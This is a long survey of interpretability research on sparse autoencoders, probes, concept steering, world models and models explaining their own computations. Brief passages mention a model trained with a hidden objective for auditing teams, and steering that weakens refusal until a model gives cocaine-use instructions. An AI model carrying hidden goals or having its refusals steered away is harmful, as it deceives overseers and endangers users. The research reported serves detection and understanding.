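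At the smallest scale, the researchers looked for parallelograms such as man, woman, king and queen, in which the step from man to woman equals the step from king to queen. They found mostly noise in the dictionary. In the model's early activations, they found that irrelevant properties, such as word length, distorted the shapes. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", but "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland", so the steps from country to capital differ even if their meaning is the same. Removing the directions that encode such properties made the parallelograms much clearer. However, the removal method, linear discriminant analysis, uses the known relations to decide what to keep, so it would tighten almost any labelled groups to some extent. The improvement is therefore weak evidence for parallelograms, and it concerns the activations more than the dictionary.

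The evidence for the middle scale is better. The team ran 50,000 documents through the model and recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens. Their best measure of this was the phi coefficient,

φ = (both × neither − only first × only second) / √(product of the four totals)

where the four totals count the stretches with and without each feature. If two features are both active in 20 of 100 stretches, neither is active in 60, and each is active alone in 10, then φ = (1,200 − 100) / 2,100 ≈ 0.52. Grouping the features by φ alone gave what the researchers call lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A third lobe separated dialogue and short messages from scientific papers.

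The grouping used no information about directions, so the team could test whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. The lobes matched groups based on direction 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. A classifier that predicted a feature's lobe from its direction did 74 standard deviations better than one given random directions. These results rule out chance, but they don't measure how strong the relation is, because with thousands of features even a modest relation is many standard deviations from chance. Some relation was also to be expected, because autoencoders often split one feature into several similar ones, which would be active in the same documents and point in similar directions.

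At the largest scale, the researchers compared the cloud of all the features with a round Gaussian cloud. The variance along the feature cloud's successive axes fell as a power law, with an exponent of −0.47 in layer 12 and about −0.25 in the first and late layers. The variance along the 100th axis is therefore about 11 percent of that along the first axis in layer 12, but about a third in the first and late layers. The researchers suggest that the middle layers may compress information into fewer directions. They don't explain why any of the three patterns forms.

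### What a larger dictionary doesn't fix

The dictionary also leaves part of each activation unexplained. Larger autoencoders leave less, but earlier work by OpenAI researchers suggested that the error levels off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this remainder:

error = activation − reconstruction

A linear map from the activation predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the reconstruction error, depending on the autoencoder, so the error is not purely random noise. For the error's squared length, the predictions explained 70 to 95 percent of the variance. The error is predictable partly because reconstructions are about 10 percent too short, but this shrinkage isn't the whole explanation, since the predicted errors pointed in quite different directions from the activations.

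The researchers then split the error into a part that a linear map can predict and the rest, the nonlinear error. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Larger autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. If the trend continues, enlarging the dictionary alone will not eliminate the nonlinear error.

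One possible explanation is that the nonlinear error isn't made of missing directions. When a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features, each with a typical strength, every active feature adds a roughly fixed amount to the vector's squared length, so a linear probe can predict the squared length. Probes did this almost perfectly for whole activations, which supports the linear hypothesis, but notably worse for the nonlinear error. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, slightly more than the 54 percent for one trained on the linear part. Restoring the nonlinear error still improved the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest.

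### 113 detection tasks

An incomplete dictionary could still be useful. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by training probes on autoencoder features. They had hoped the features would help because an ordinary probe can easily fit noise when it has few examples and thousands of dimensions. If the dictionary already contains the right concept, a probe that uses only a few of its features should be much less likely to fit noise.

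The team, which included Tegmark and Neel Nanda, collected 113 yes-or-no datasets for tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines, happy tweets, places in Manhattan and sentences that follow logically from others. Most experiments used the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained logistic regression on them.

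Their baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small MLPs, all applied directly to the activations. For the main comparison, the researchers imitated a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on separate test data. They did this with and without the autoencoder probes among the options. Choosing the best of many autoencoders by its test score would have overstated its performance, because the top score would partly reflect luck.

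With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Effect of autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Between 5 and 95 percent of examples positive | No average gain |
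| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No average gain over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Test texts translated or otherwise altered, in 8 datasets | Often worse than logistic regression |

One feature that failed on changed inputs detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature seems to represent the English phrase, while an ordinary probe could use any representation the model shares between languages.

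### Why the apparent wins vanished

Researchers at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that autoencoder probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found such an advantage in only 2.2 percent of cases. The Anthropic probes also used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the autoencoder probes' share of wins rose to 19.6 percent.

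But the autoencoder probe now had information from the whole text, while the ordinary probe still had only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had taken the highest value of each coordinate, which works poorly because single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. The team therefore trained a baseline that learns which tokens to look at:

score = sum over tokens of a_t (x_t · v)

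Here x_t is the activation at token t, v is the probe's direction, and the weights a_t are the softmax of x_t · q, where q is a second learned direction. With this option available, the autoencoder's share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

Two apparent successes at finding faults in data had the same outcome. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature that responds to full stops separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.82. From this, the researchers learned that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later ran the ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

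The other case was CoLA, a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature's classifications often differed from the labels, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. Three language models voted on 1,000 sentences and rejected 25 percent of the labels. Logistic regression also exposed many of the same errors. The single feature did considerably better than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, but the two had about the same accuracy on all the sentences together, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. A ten-point lead on a quarter of the sentences would be cancelled out by a deficit of about three points on the rest.

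Among eight types of sparse autoencoder published in 2023 and 2024, newer ones performed slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Discovery and detection

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that detection is the wrong test, because training a detector requires a named concept and labelled examples, and an autoencoder's main advantage is that it needs neither. Kantamneni and colleagues accept part of this, noting that an ordinary probe gives one coarse direction, but an autoencoder can divide the same signal into several features that researchers can examine separately. They also concede that even a perfect autoencoder might improve probes only slightly.

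The order of events in their own study supports the defence. The researchers noticed the full stops and the bad CoLA labels through the autoencoder, and only afterwards reproduced the findings with ordinary probes, which is easier than discovering them. The weekday circle was also discovered with an autoencoder. In an experiment that Li and colleagues cite, Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged several teams to find it. One team found it quickly by looking at which autoencoder features were active when the prompts suggested worrying behaviour, and then at training texts that activated the same features.

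These are selected successes, though, and people had to recognize what they were looking at. The automatic labels can also mislead. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A fair test of discovery would compare how often people find planted problems with and without an autoencoder in the same amount of time. This would be close to the engineering standard that Hadfield-Menell's group proposed.

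### Recursive feature machines

Researchers who already know which concept they want to find can use labels from the start. In MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, an assistant professor of mathematics at MIT, compares unsupervised search to fishing with a big net and his own method to using bait for one species. He developed the method with Daniel Beaglehole and Mikhail Belkin of UC San Diego and Enric Boix-Adserà, and they published it in *Science* in February 2026.

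Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, an earlier version of the paper, describe the core of the method, the recursive feature machine. It predicts whether a concept is present by comparing a new activation z with each labelled activation x:

similarity(x, z) = exp(−√((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)) / L)

The constant L sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and the matrix M sets how much each direction counts. At first all directions count equally. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

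1. Fit a predictor f, a weighted sum of similarities to the labelled examples.
2. Replace M with the average of ∇f ∇fᵀ over the examples, where ∇f is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activation.

Directions that strongly affect the prediction therefore count more in the next round. Suppose a concept is present when the first of two numbers is near zero, and the second number is irrelevant. The gradient might be (2, 0) on one side of zero and (−2, 0) on the other. These gradients average to zero, which would hide the first number's effect. The average of the products is a matrix with 4 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so only the first number counts. The main eigenvectors of M are the directions for the concept. There can be several, which would suit a feature like the weekday circle.

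The researchers detect a concept by combining the directions from all layers in a final predictor. They steer the model by adding one direction per layer to the activations. The table gives the percentage accuracy on three tests related to hallucination, or made-up content, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The task in HaluEval-Wild is to identify which of six types of risky question a user has written.

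| Method | HaluEval | FAVA | HaluEval-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature machine, all layers | 93.8 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 61.4 | 66.7 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Feature machine, best layer | 91.6 | 63.9 | 70.2 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 57.8 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

The best result in every column includes feature machines, but their lead over linear methods is small, and the margins of error on FAVA and HaluEval-Wild are about three to nine points. Most of the advantage over GPT-4o seems to come from training any kind of probe on labelled activations, since GPT-4o had only a prompt. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports much larger leads. On a jailbreak test with Llama-3.1-8B, feature machines averaged 89.6 percent across layers, against 66.4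 percent for LoRA and 64.3 percent for ReFT. But LoRA and ReFT are methods for fine-tuning a model with less compute, so the comparison doesn't show how feature machines would do against a good linear probe.

The steering results in the *Science* study are broader, covering 512 concepts in five classes: fears, experts, moods, places and personas. For "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 others. A steered model then explained a famous photograph of the Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, finding and steering a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor and fewer than 500 examples. Steering improved translation from Python to C++, but weakening the concept of refusal made a model give instructions for using cocaine.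 Newer and larger models were easier to steer, though the team could not test closed models such as Claude.

The method needs someone to name the concept first, so it competes with autoencoders at detection and steering but not at discovery.

### The linear hypothesis in 2026

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that a model stores every concept as a single direction, now looks doubtful. The circular features are clear counterexamples, and the nonlinear error may include others. The weak form, which applies to only some concepts, has gained support, because adding one direction per layer can steer a model towards hundreds of concepts.

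Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, argue that the hypothesis leaves basic questions unanswered, including what a concept is and why its representation should be linear. They propose treating a concept as a region instead of a direction. Since each token's score is a linear function of the final activation, the activations for which "dog" scores highest form a region with flat sides. A flat boundary can therefore always separate this region from the one for "cat".

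This isn't guaranteed for a category such as "pet", which combines many regions. Ma and Wolfinger derive a condition that a computer can check for each pair of categories. Their definition makes linearity exact for single tokens, but it gives no obvious region to a property that no token names, such as the truth of a whole statement.

They also complain that researchers have not compared some proposed geometric structures with random ones. In 2025, Golechha and colleagues found that patterns others had reported for categories and hierarchies of concepts also appear for random, meaningless sets of concepts, simply because the space has so many dimensions. The evidence for the weekday circle is stronger, since moving a point around the circle changes the day the model gives as its answer.

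## 2024–2026: Whether models form a coherent and shared picture of the world

Probes can recover the contents of a beaker or the latitude of a city from a model's activations, but a model can store many correct facts without combining them consistently. Two questions therefore remain open: whether a model treats the same situation the same way regardless of the sequence of events that led to it (coherence), and whether separately trained models come to represent the world in similar ways (convergence).

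### Two tests from automata theory

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models form a coherent picture of worlds simple enough to write down completely. Each world is a finite automaton, a list of states with rules for which moves are possible in each state and where they lead. Board games and street maps can both be described this way.

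Earlier researchers had mostly checked whether a model's most likely next move was legal. To show how little this proves, the team described a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that stores nothing about the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of states.

A better test must look beyond the next turn, as an invented town shows. The town has one street with four junctions, A, B, C and D, from west to east, and a car starts at A. After "east" the car is at B, and after "east, east" it is at C. The legal next turns are east and west at both junctions, but the car can go east twice from B and only once from C. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, guarantees that some sequence of moves separates any two states of a minimal automaton, though the sequence may be long.

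Vafa and colleagues built two tests on this idea:

- **Compression:** Two routes lead to the same state, as "east" and "east, east, west" both lead to B. The model should allow exactly the same continuations after both, and the score is the average share of pairs for which it does.
- **Distinction:** Two routes lead to different states. Recall is the share of the truly separating continuations that also separate the routes for the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are real.

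A model counts as allowing a continuation if it gives each turn in that continuation a probability above 1 percent. Results can depend on this cutoff, so *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that uses adversarial sequences and requires no cutoff.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The team applied the tests to transformers trained on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model was trained on shortest routes, one on the shortest routes found after randomly altering street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

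| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | ~100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | ~100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | ~100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The first model found the shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. When the researchers simulated detours by replacing just 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell to 69 percent.

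Some of this weakness may come from the training data. A model trained only on efficient routes is likely to give a legal but inefficient turn a probability below 1 percent, which lowers its recall even if it represents the street correctly. That explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk model, which still treated two routes to the same place differently in half of the cases.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from 6,400 routes generated by the random-walk model. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a generated route required one. The map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes weren't just random errors. Even so, an incoherent map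 can be good enough for a task close to the training data. This model still produced valid routes 97 percent of the time when half of its turns were random detours.

The tests gave similar results on other tasks. A model trained on championship Othello games did badly on both tests, while one trained on randomly generated games did well, probably because random play covers more positions. The language model GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted different further statements after each set.

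### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model could also fail to use its picture of the world when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with an "inductive bias probe", which briefly trains the whole model on a new task and examines how the model generalizes, rather than reading its activations as an ordinary probe does.

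In the invented town, the researchers would give each junction a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a few labelled routes. They would repeat this with many random labellings. If the model has learned the map, its predictions for two routes to B should agree every time, but those for a route to B and a route to C should often differ.

For their main experiment, the team trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The model predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of such a system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of this state and trained a copy of the model on each. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

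They also trained the model to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which follows

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the data, on the model's predictions for five sets of solar systems. It found five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method that received the true state and predicted from the most similar examples led to Newton's formula all five times, so the examples contained enough information.

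The model could predict orbits without this law for the same reason Kepler could. Knowing a planet's elliptical path and how its speed varies along that path is enough to find its next position, and neither requires a concept of force.

A light planet's mass hardly affects its own path, so the model may have been unable to learn the masses from the orbits. But the researchers gave the model two true forces from each test system, so only the distance still varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ). They point out that in 2023, Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

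Vafa and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict the next token treat different states as the same when those states allow the same next tokens. In Othello, for example, different boards can allow the same moves. On a scale where 1 means a model fully distinguishes different boards, the transformer scored 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The gap supports this explanation but is modest.

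The probe also doesn't capture everything the model learned. Training on Othello games lowered the transformer's overall score for separating boards from 0.84 to 0.62, compared with the same network starting from random weights. But it raised accuracy on a new task, deciding which colour had more pieces, from 75 to 96 percent, so the model had evidently learned something useful about the board. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions.

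The team also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten force values from each of five solar systems, without telling them that the values were forces. The models' predictions for the remaining values were mostly poor. The test was small and the models have since been replaced, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

### The Platonic hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues in Isola's group proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows of real things on a cave wall, with images and text as the shadows.

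Activations from two models can't be compared number by number, so the researchers compared which items each model places close together. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images nearest to the image in a vision model and the ten captions nearest to the caption in a language model. The score is

alignment = average of (number of neighbours in common) / 10

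If two of the ten neighbours match, that pair scores 0.2.

Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks were more similar to each other. The highest alignment between language and vision in the main comparison was about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

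The researchers think the trend occurs because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are also more likely to find the best representation if one exists, and training favours simple solutions. This explanation is plausible for general-purpose models, but the researchers accept that a specialised system may do better with a shortcut that other systems don't share.

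They also derived a possible endpoint. Some models learn by distinguishing things that occur together from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity of a and b in such a model approaches

log(P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))) + constant

Suppose two events each occur in 10 percent of scenes. By chance, they would occur together in 1 percent. If they occur together in 4 percent, the logarithm of the ratio is log 4, or about 1.39. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, these frequencies are the same in pictures and text, so both models learn the same similarities.

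Colours gave some support for this. The researchers arranged colours in two ways, by how often they appear close together in photographs and by how similar the words for them are in language models. Both arrangements roughly matched how people perceive colours. But most things don't have exactly one picture and one description. Huh and colleagues give the examples of a total solar eclipse, which words can't fully convey, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

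### Chance, coarse categories and shared data

Two models can look similar by accident. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that chance similarity grows with model size for many common measures. For centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall arrangement of all the items, chance similarity is roughly proportional to

width of the activations / number of items

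Chance matches are also more likely between deeper models, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, and two 32-layer models give 1,024.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, and repeated the whole analysis many times. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

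(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the score is below τ

A raw score of 0.5 with τ = 0.4 therefore becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour measure. Chance alone would give the nearest-neighbour measure a score of only 10/1,023, or about 0.01, whatever the models' width, so it doesn't explain Huh and colleagues' main result. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

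*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that even this agreement is coarse. In a collection of 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours of a car may include almost any other vehicle. With millions to choose from, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, alignment between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

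Finding the ten closest of 15 million items is a much harder test, but pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. When the researchers counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest ten, the agreement between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore share something closer to broad categories than to a detailed picture. Longer captions improved the match, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

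The tendency of more capable language models to align better with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that newer ones with higher scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer aligned better. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction.

Shared training data offers a simpler explanation for the agreement that remains. Pictures and texts on the internet are largely about the same things, so models trained on them should agree on broad categories even without a general tendency to converge. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are supposed to converge to.

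### A shared space inside one model

The evidence is stronger for shared representations within a single model. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, an MIT-led team (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a language model places inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are English, Chinese, code, images or sound. Unlike comparing separate models, testing this requires no translation between two sets of activations.

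In the middle layers of four language models, the activations for English sentences and their Chinese translations were more similar than those for unrelated sentences. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies a model's output vectors to its intermediate activations to show which word each activation would favour. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its activations from about layer 17 to layer 31 were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern was reversed. After a comma in a Python list, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the word "and".

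Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models use this space:

- Adding the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" changed the tone of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as using words from those languages.
- In sums such as "4=1+", they pushed the activation from "three" towards "two". In up to 90 percent or more of cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then added "+1" to keep the sum correct.
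- Replacing the activations for one colour in an image with a vector for another colour's English name changed the reported colour as intended in over 80 percent of 48 cases, at the best layer.

These results show that English words can influence how a model processes other kinds of input. The corrected sums are less informative than they seem, because once the model has written "4=1+2", it can add "+1" based only on that text.

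The hypothesis takes its name from a theory that one region of the human brain combines meaning from all the senses. *Many languages, one common neural code* (Veerakone, 2026) reports that MIT neuroscientists used multilingual models to predict brain responses in people who together spoke 21 languages. This suggests that brains process different languages in similar ways, but it doesn't show that models and brains use the same mechanism.

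### Similar representations without coherence

Alignment measures which things a model treats as similar, while coherence concerns what the model does once it reaches a situation. A model can have one without the other, as a small addition to the invented town shows. Suppose the model's activation has two numbers, the car's position and a leftover trace of its route. After "east" the activation is (2, 0), and after "east, east, west" it is (2, 1). A probe reads the position correctly both times. But if the model allows "east, east" only when the two numbers add up to 2 or less, it allows that continuation after the first route to B but not after the second.

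A second model with the same activations would have a perfect alignment score with the first and could make the same mistake. Two models could also both be coherent, following the street without error, but differ in which neighbours they store closest together. One could store B closest to A, and the other could store it closest to D.

The random-walk taxi model resembles the first case, since a probe found the taxi's location 99 percent of the time but the model's compression score was only 0.50. Separately trained models could even converge by sharing such faults. If next-token training encourages models to merge situations that allow the same next step, they may agree because they ignore the same differences.

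## 2025–2026: Training language models to describe their own workings

Probes, sparse autoencoders and interpretability agents all study a model from the outside. Andreas would like to rely on them less. He told Zewe in November 2026 that researchers could instead "train models to talk about themselves in a way that is accurate". Ordinary training doesn't teach models to do this, because it never compares a model's explanation with its computation. Andreas's group adds that comparison by using the outside methods to produce correct answers, then training a model on them.

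### Questions with known answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, worked at MIT and Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. They trained "explainer" models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What inputs activate a given direction in the residual stream? The answers came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the entries of sparse autoencoders.
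- How does the output change if an activation from another text replaces the original one? The team found the answers by activation patching. For example, copying an activation from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" might change the answer from France to Italy.
- Would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint that comes with it? The team removed the hint and ran the model again.

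Because words can't express a vector, Li and colleagues ask about a direction by leaving a gap in the question, as in "What does ___ mean at layer 12?", and inserting the vector there in place of a token's embedding. If the direction responds to Tokyo, New York and Paris, the explainer should write something like "city names". When the explainer is a different kind of model from the one being explained, a learned matrix (the projection) first converts the vector into a form the explainer can use.

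The team's privileged access hypothesis is that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The model being explained stays fixed, so "its own" means only that the explainer started as a copy of that model.

The table shows how well different explainers described directions in Llama-3.1-8B. For dictionary entries left out of training, GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each description matched the Neuronpedia label, with 100 as a perfect match. Whole activations have no such labels, so another model used each description to predict where in a text the direction would be active. The score is 100 times the correlation between predicted and real activity. The second column compares the explainer's own activations with the target's on the same texts.

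| Explainer | Similarity to target (%) | Dictionary entries | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 100 | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97 | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85 | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, projection trained in advance | 21 | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial projection | – | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 70.3 | 21.1 |
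| Label of the most similar training entry | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 100 | 40.1 | 43.3 |

### Self-access or similarity

The target model beat Qwen3-8B and a much larger Llama model, but it did no better than the closely related Llama-3-8B. If the advantage came from being the same model, Llama-3-8B should have done worse. A simpler explanation is that the two models represent the same things with nearly the same directions, so a vector from one already works for the other.

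The results for the 70B model support this. In one version, before the main training, the team trained the projection to map the target's activations to the 70B model's own activations for the same text. This raised the 70B model's score from 63.9 to 74.1, so much of its disadvantage had come from a poor mapping. Li and colleagues conclude that similar activations predict good explanations.

The model most similar to the target did not always score highest, though. When the target was Gemma-2-9B, a copy of it scored 43.5, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1. Training in following instructions seems to have mattered more in this case than an exact match with the target.

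The distinction may not matter to someone who wants explanations with little effort, because a copy of the target is always available. With 1,024 training entries per layer, less than 1 percent of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 percent of its final score on dictionary entries. Qwen3-8B reached only 35 percent of its own, lower final score.

On the other two kinds of question, Li and colleagues compared only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

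| Target | Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

Each model was best at explaining itself, and training was essential. Without training, Qwen3-8B answered 5 percent of the patching questions and 9 percent of the hint questions correctly, and it seldom predicted that removing a hint would change its answer.

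In the patching task, however, the explainer hardly needed the activation. When the team trained Qwen3-8B without the patched vector, it still got 59.9 percent right, more than Llama-3.1-8B did with it. So most of Qwen3-8B's advantage must come from the question's text and from what it already has in common with the target.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), from Northeastern University and elsewhere, reports a similar problem in other methods that turn activations into words. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 64 percent of questions correctly when given only the original text and a question about it, such as which currency a country uses. A trained method that received the activations scored the same. When the describing model contained information that the target model lacked, its descriptions often reflected that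 information. This objection applies less to the dictionary entries, because their explainer receives a direction without any text.

### Mistakes in the labels

An explainer trained on automatic labels is also trained on their mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the lowest score and blamed the explainer for only about 28 percent of them. In about 44 percent, the label itself was wrong or vague. For example, one dictionary entry responded to phrases like "rather than", and the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but the label described technical terms about computation.

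Training on many labels can thus average out some random errors. The explainer's descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the labels did, scoring 45.1 against 43.3. But if the labelling method repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, the explainer will probably learn it. Checking low scores can't reveal this, because an explainer that repeats a wrong label gets the maximum score. Li and colleagues recommend checking such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

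### Explanations that follow a changing model

The labels for hint questions are more reliable, because they come from running the model with and without the hint. But training a model to explain itself also changes its behaviour, so the labels can soon go out of date.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, a study from Andreas's group, tested what a model learns from such old labels. They trained Qwen3-8B to minimize

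−log P(old explanation) + λ × KL(original answers, current answers)

The first term rewards reproducing the old explanation. The second measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original ones, and λ sets how strongly training keeps them close to the originals.

Suppose a question comes with "Hint: A". The original model answers A with the hint and B without it, so the label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. After training, the model answers B with or without the hint. The old label is now wrong, and the correct explanation would be that the answer stays B.

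When the old label conflicted with the trained model's current behaviour, the model's explanation matched the behaviour 79 percent of the time, although it had never trained on a label for that behaviour. The figure was 82 percent for a task about judging people in Reddit posts and 63 percent for one about whether a user's stated role affects refusals. Without the second term, the model's behaviour drifted further, and its explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

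To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the changed model's answers and explanations. The copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 percent of the time, while the changed model explained itself correctly about 88 percent of the time. This is better evidence of self-access than the comparison between Llama and Qwen, because here the outside explainer was closely related to the model it explained.

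The researchers suspect that when the model explains an answer, it reuses the computation that produced the answer. To test this, they paired questions that had the same hint, where the hint changed the model's answer to only one of them, and copied activations between the two. If the explanation and answer share a computation, copied activations that strongly affect one should strongly affect the other. Across layers and positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the second term and 0.20 in the original model.

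The high correlation shows that the same places in the network matter for both, but it does not identify a shared mechanism. For the answer the model would give without the hint, the correlation was weaker and appeared in only one direction of copying. Guo and colleagues have no explanation for this.

Training on another model's labels also worked. Llama's explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53 percent of examples, but a Qwen model trained entirely on Llama's labels still explained its own behaviour better than it explained that of either original model, though its accuracy fell to 69 percent. When the team varied the share of labels that matched the model's current behaviour, explanations followed behaviour if at least 70 percent matched and collapsed at 60 percent or less. Agreement between labels and behaviour can't be the only condition, because higher learning rates made the model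 drift further from its labels yet strengthened the effect.

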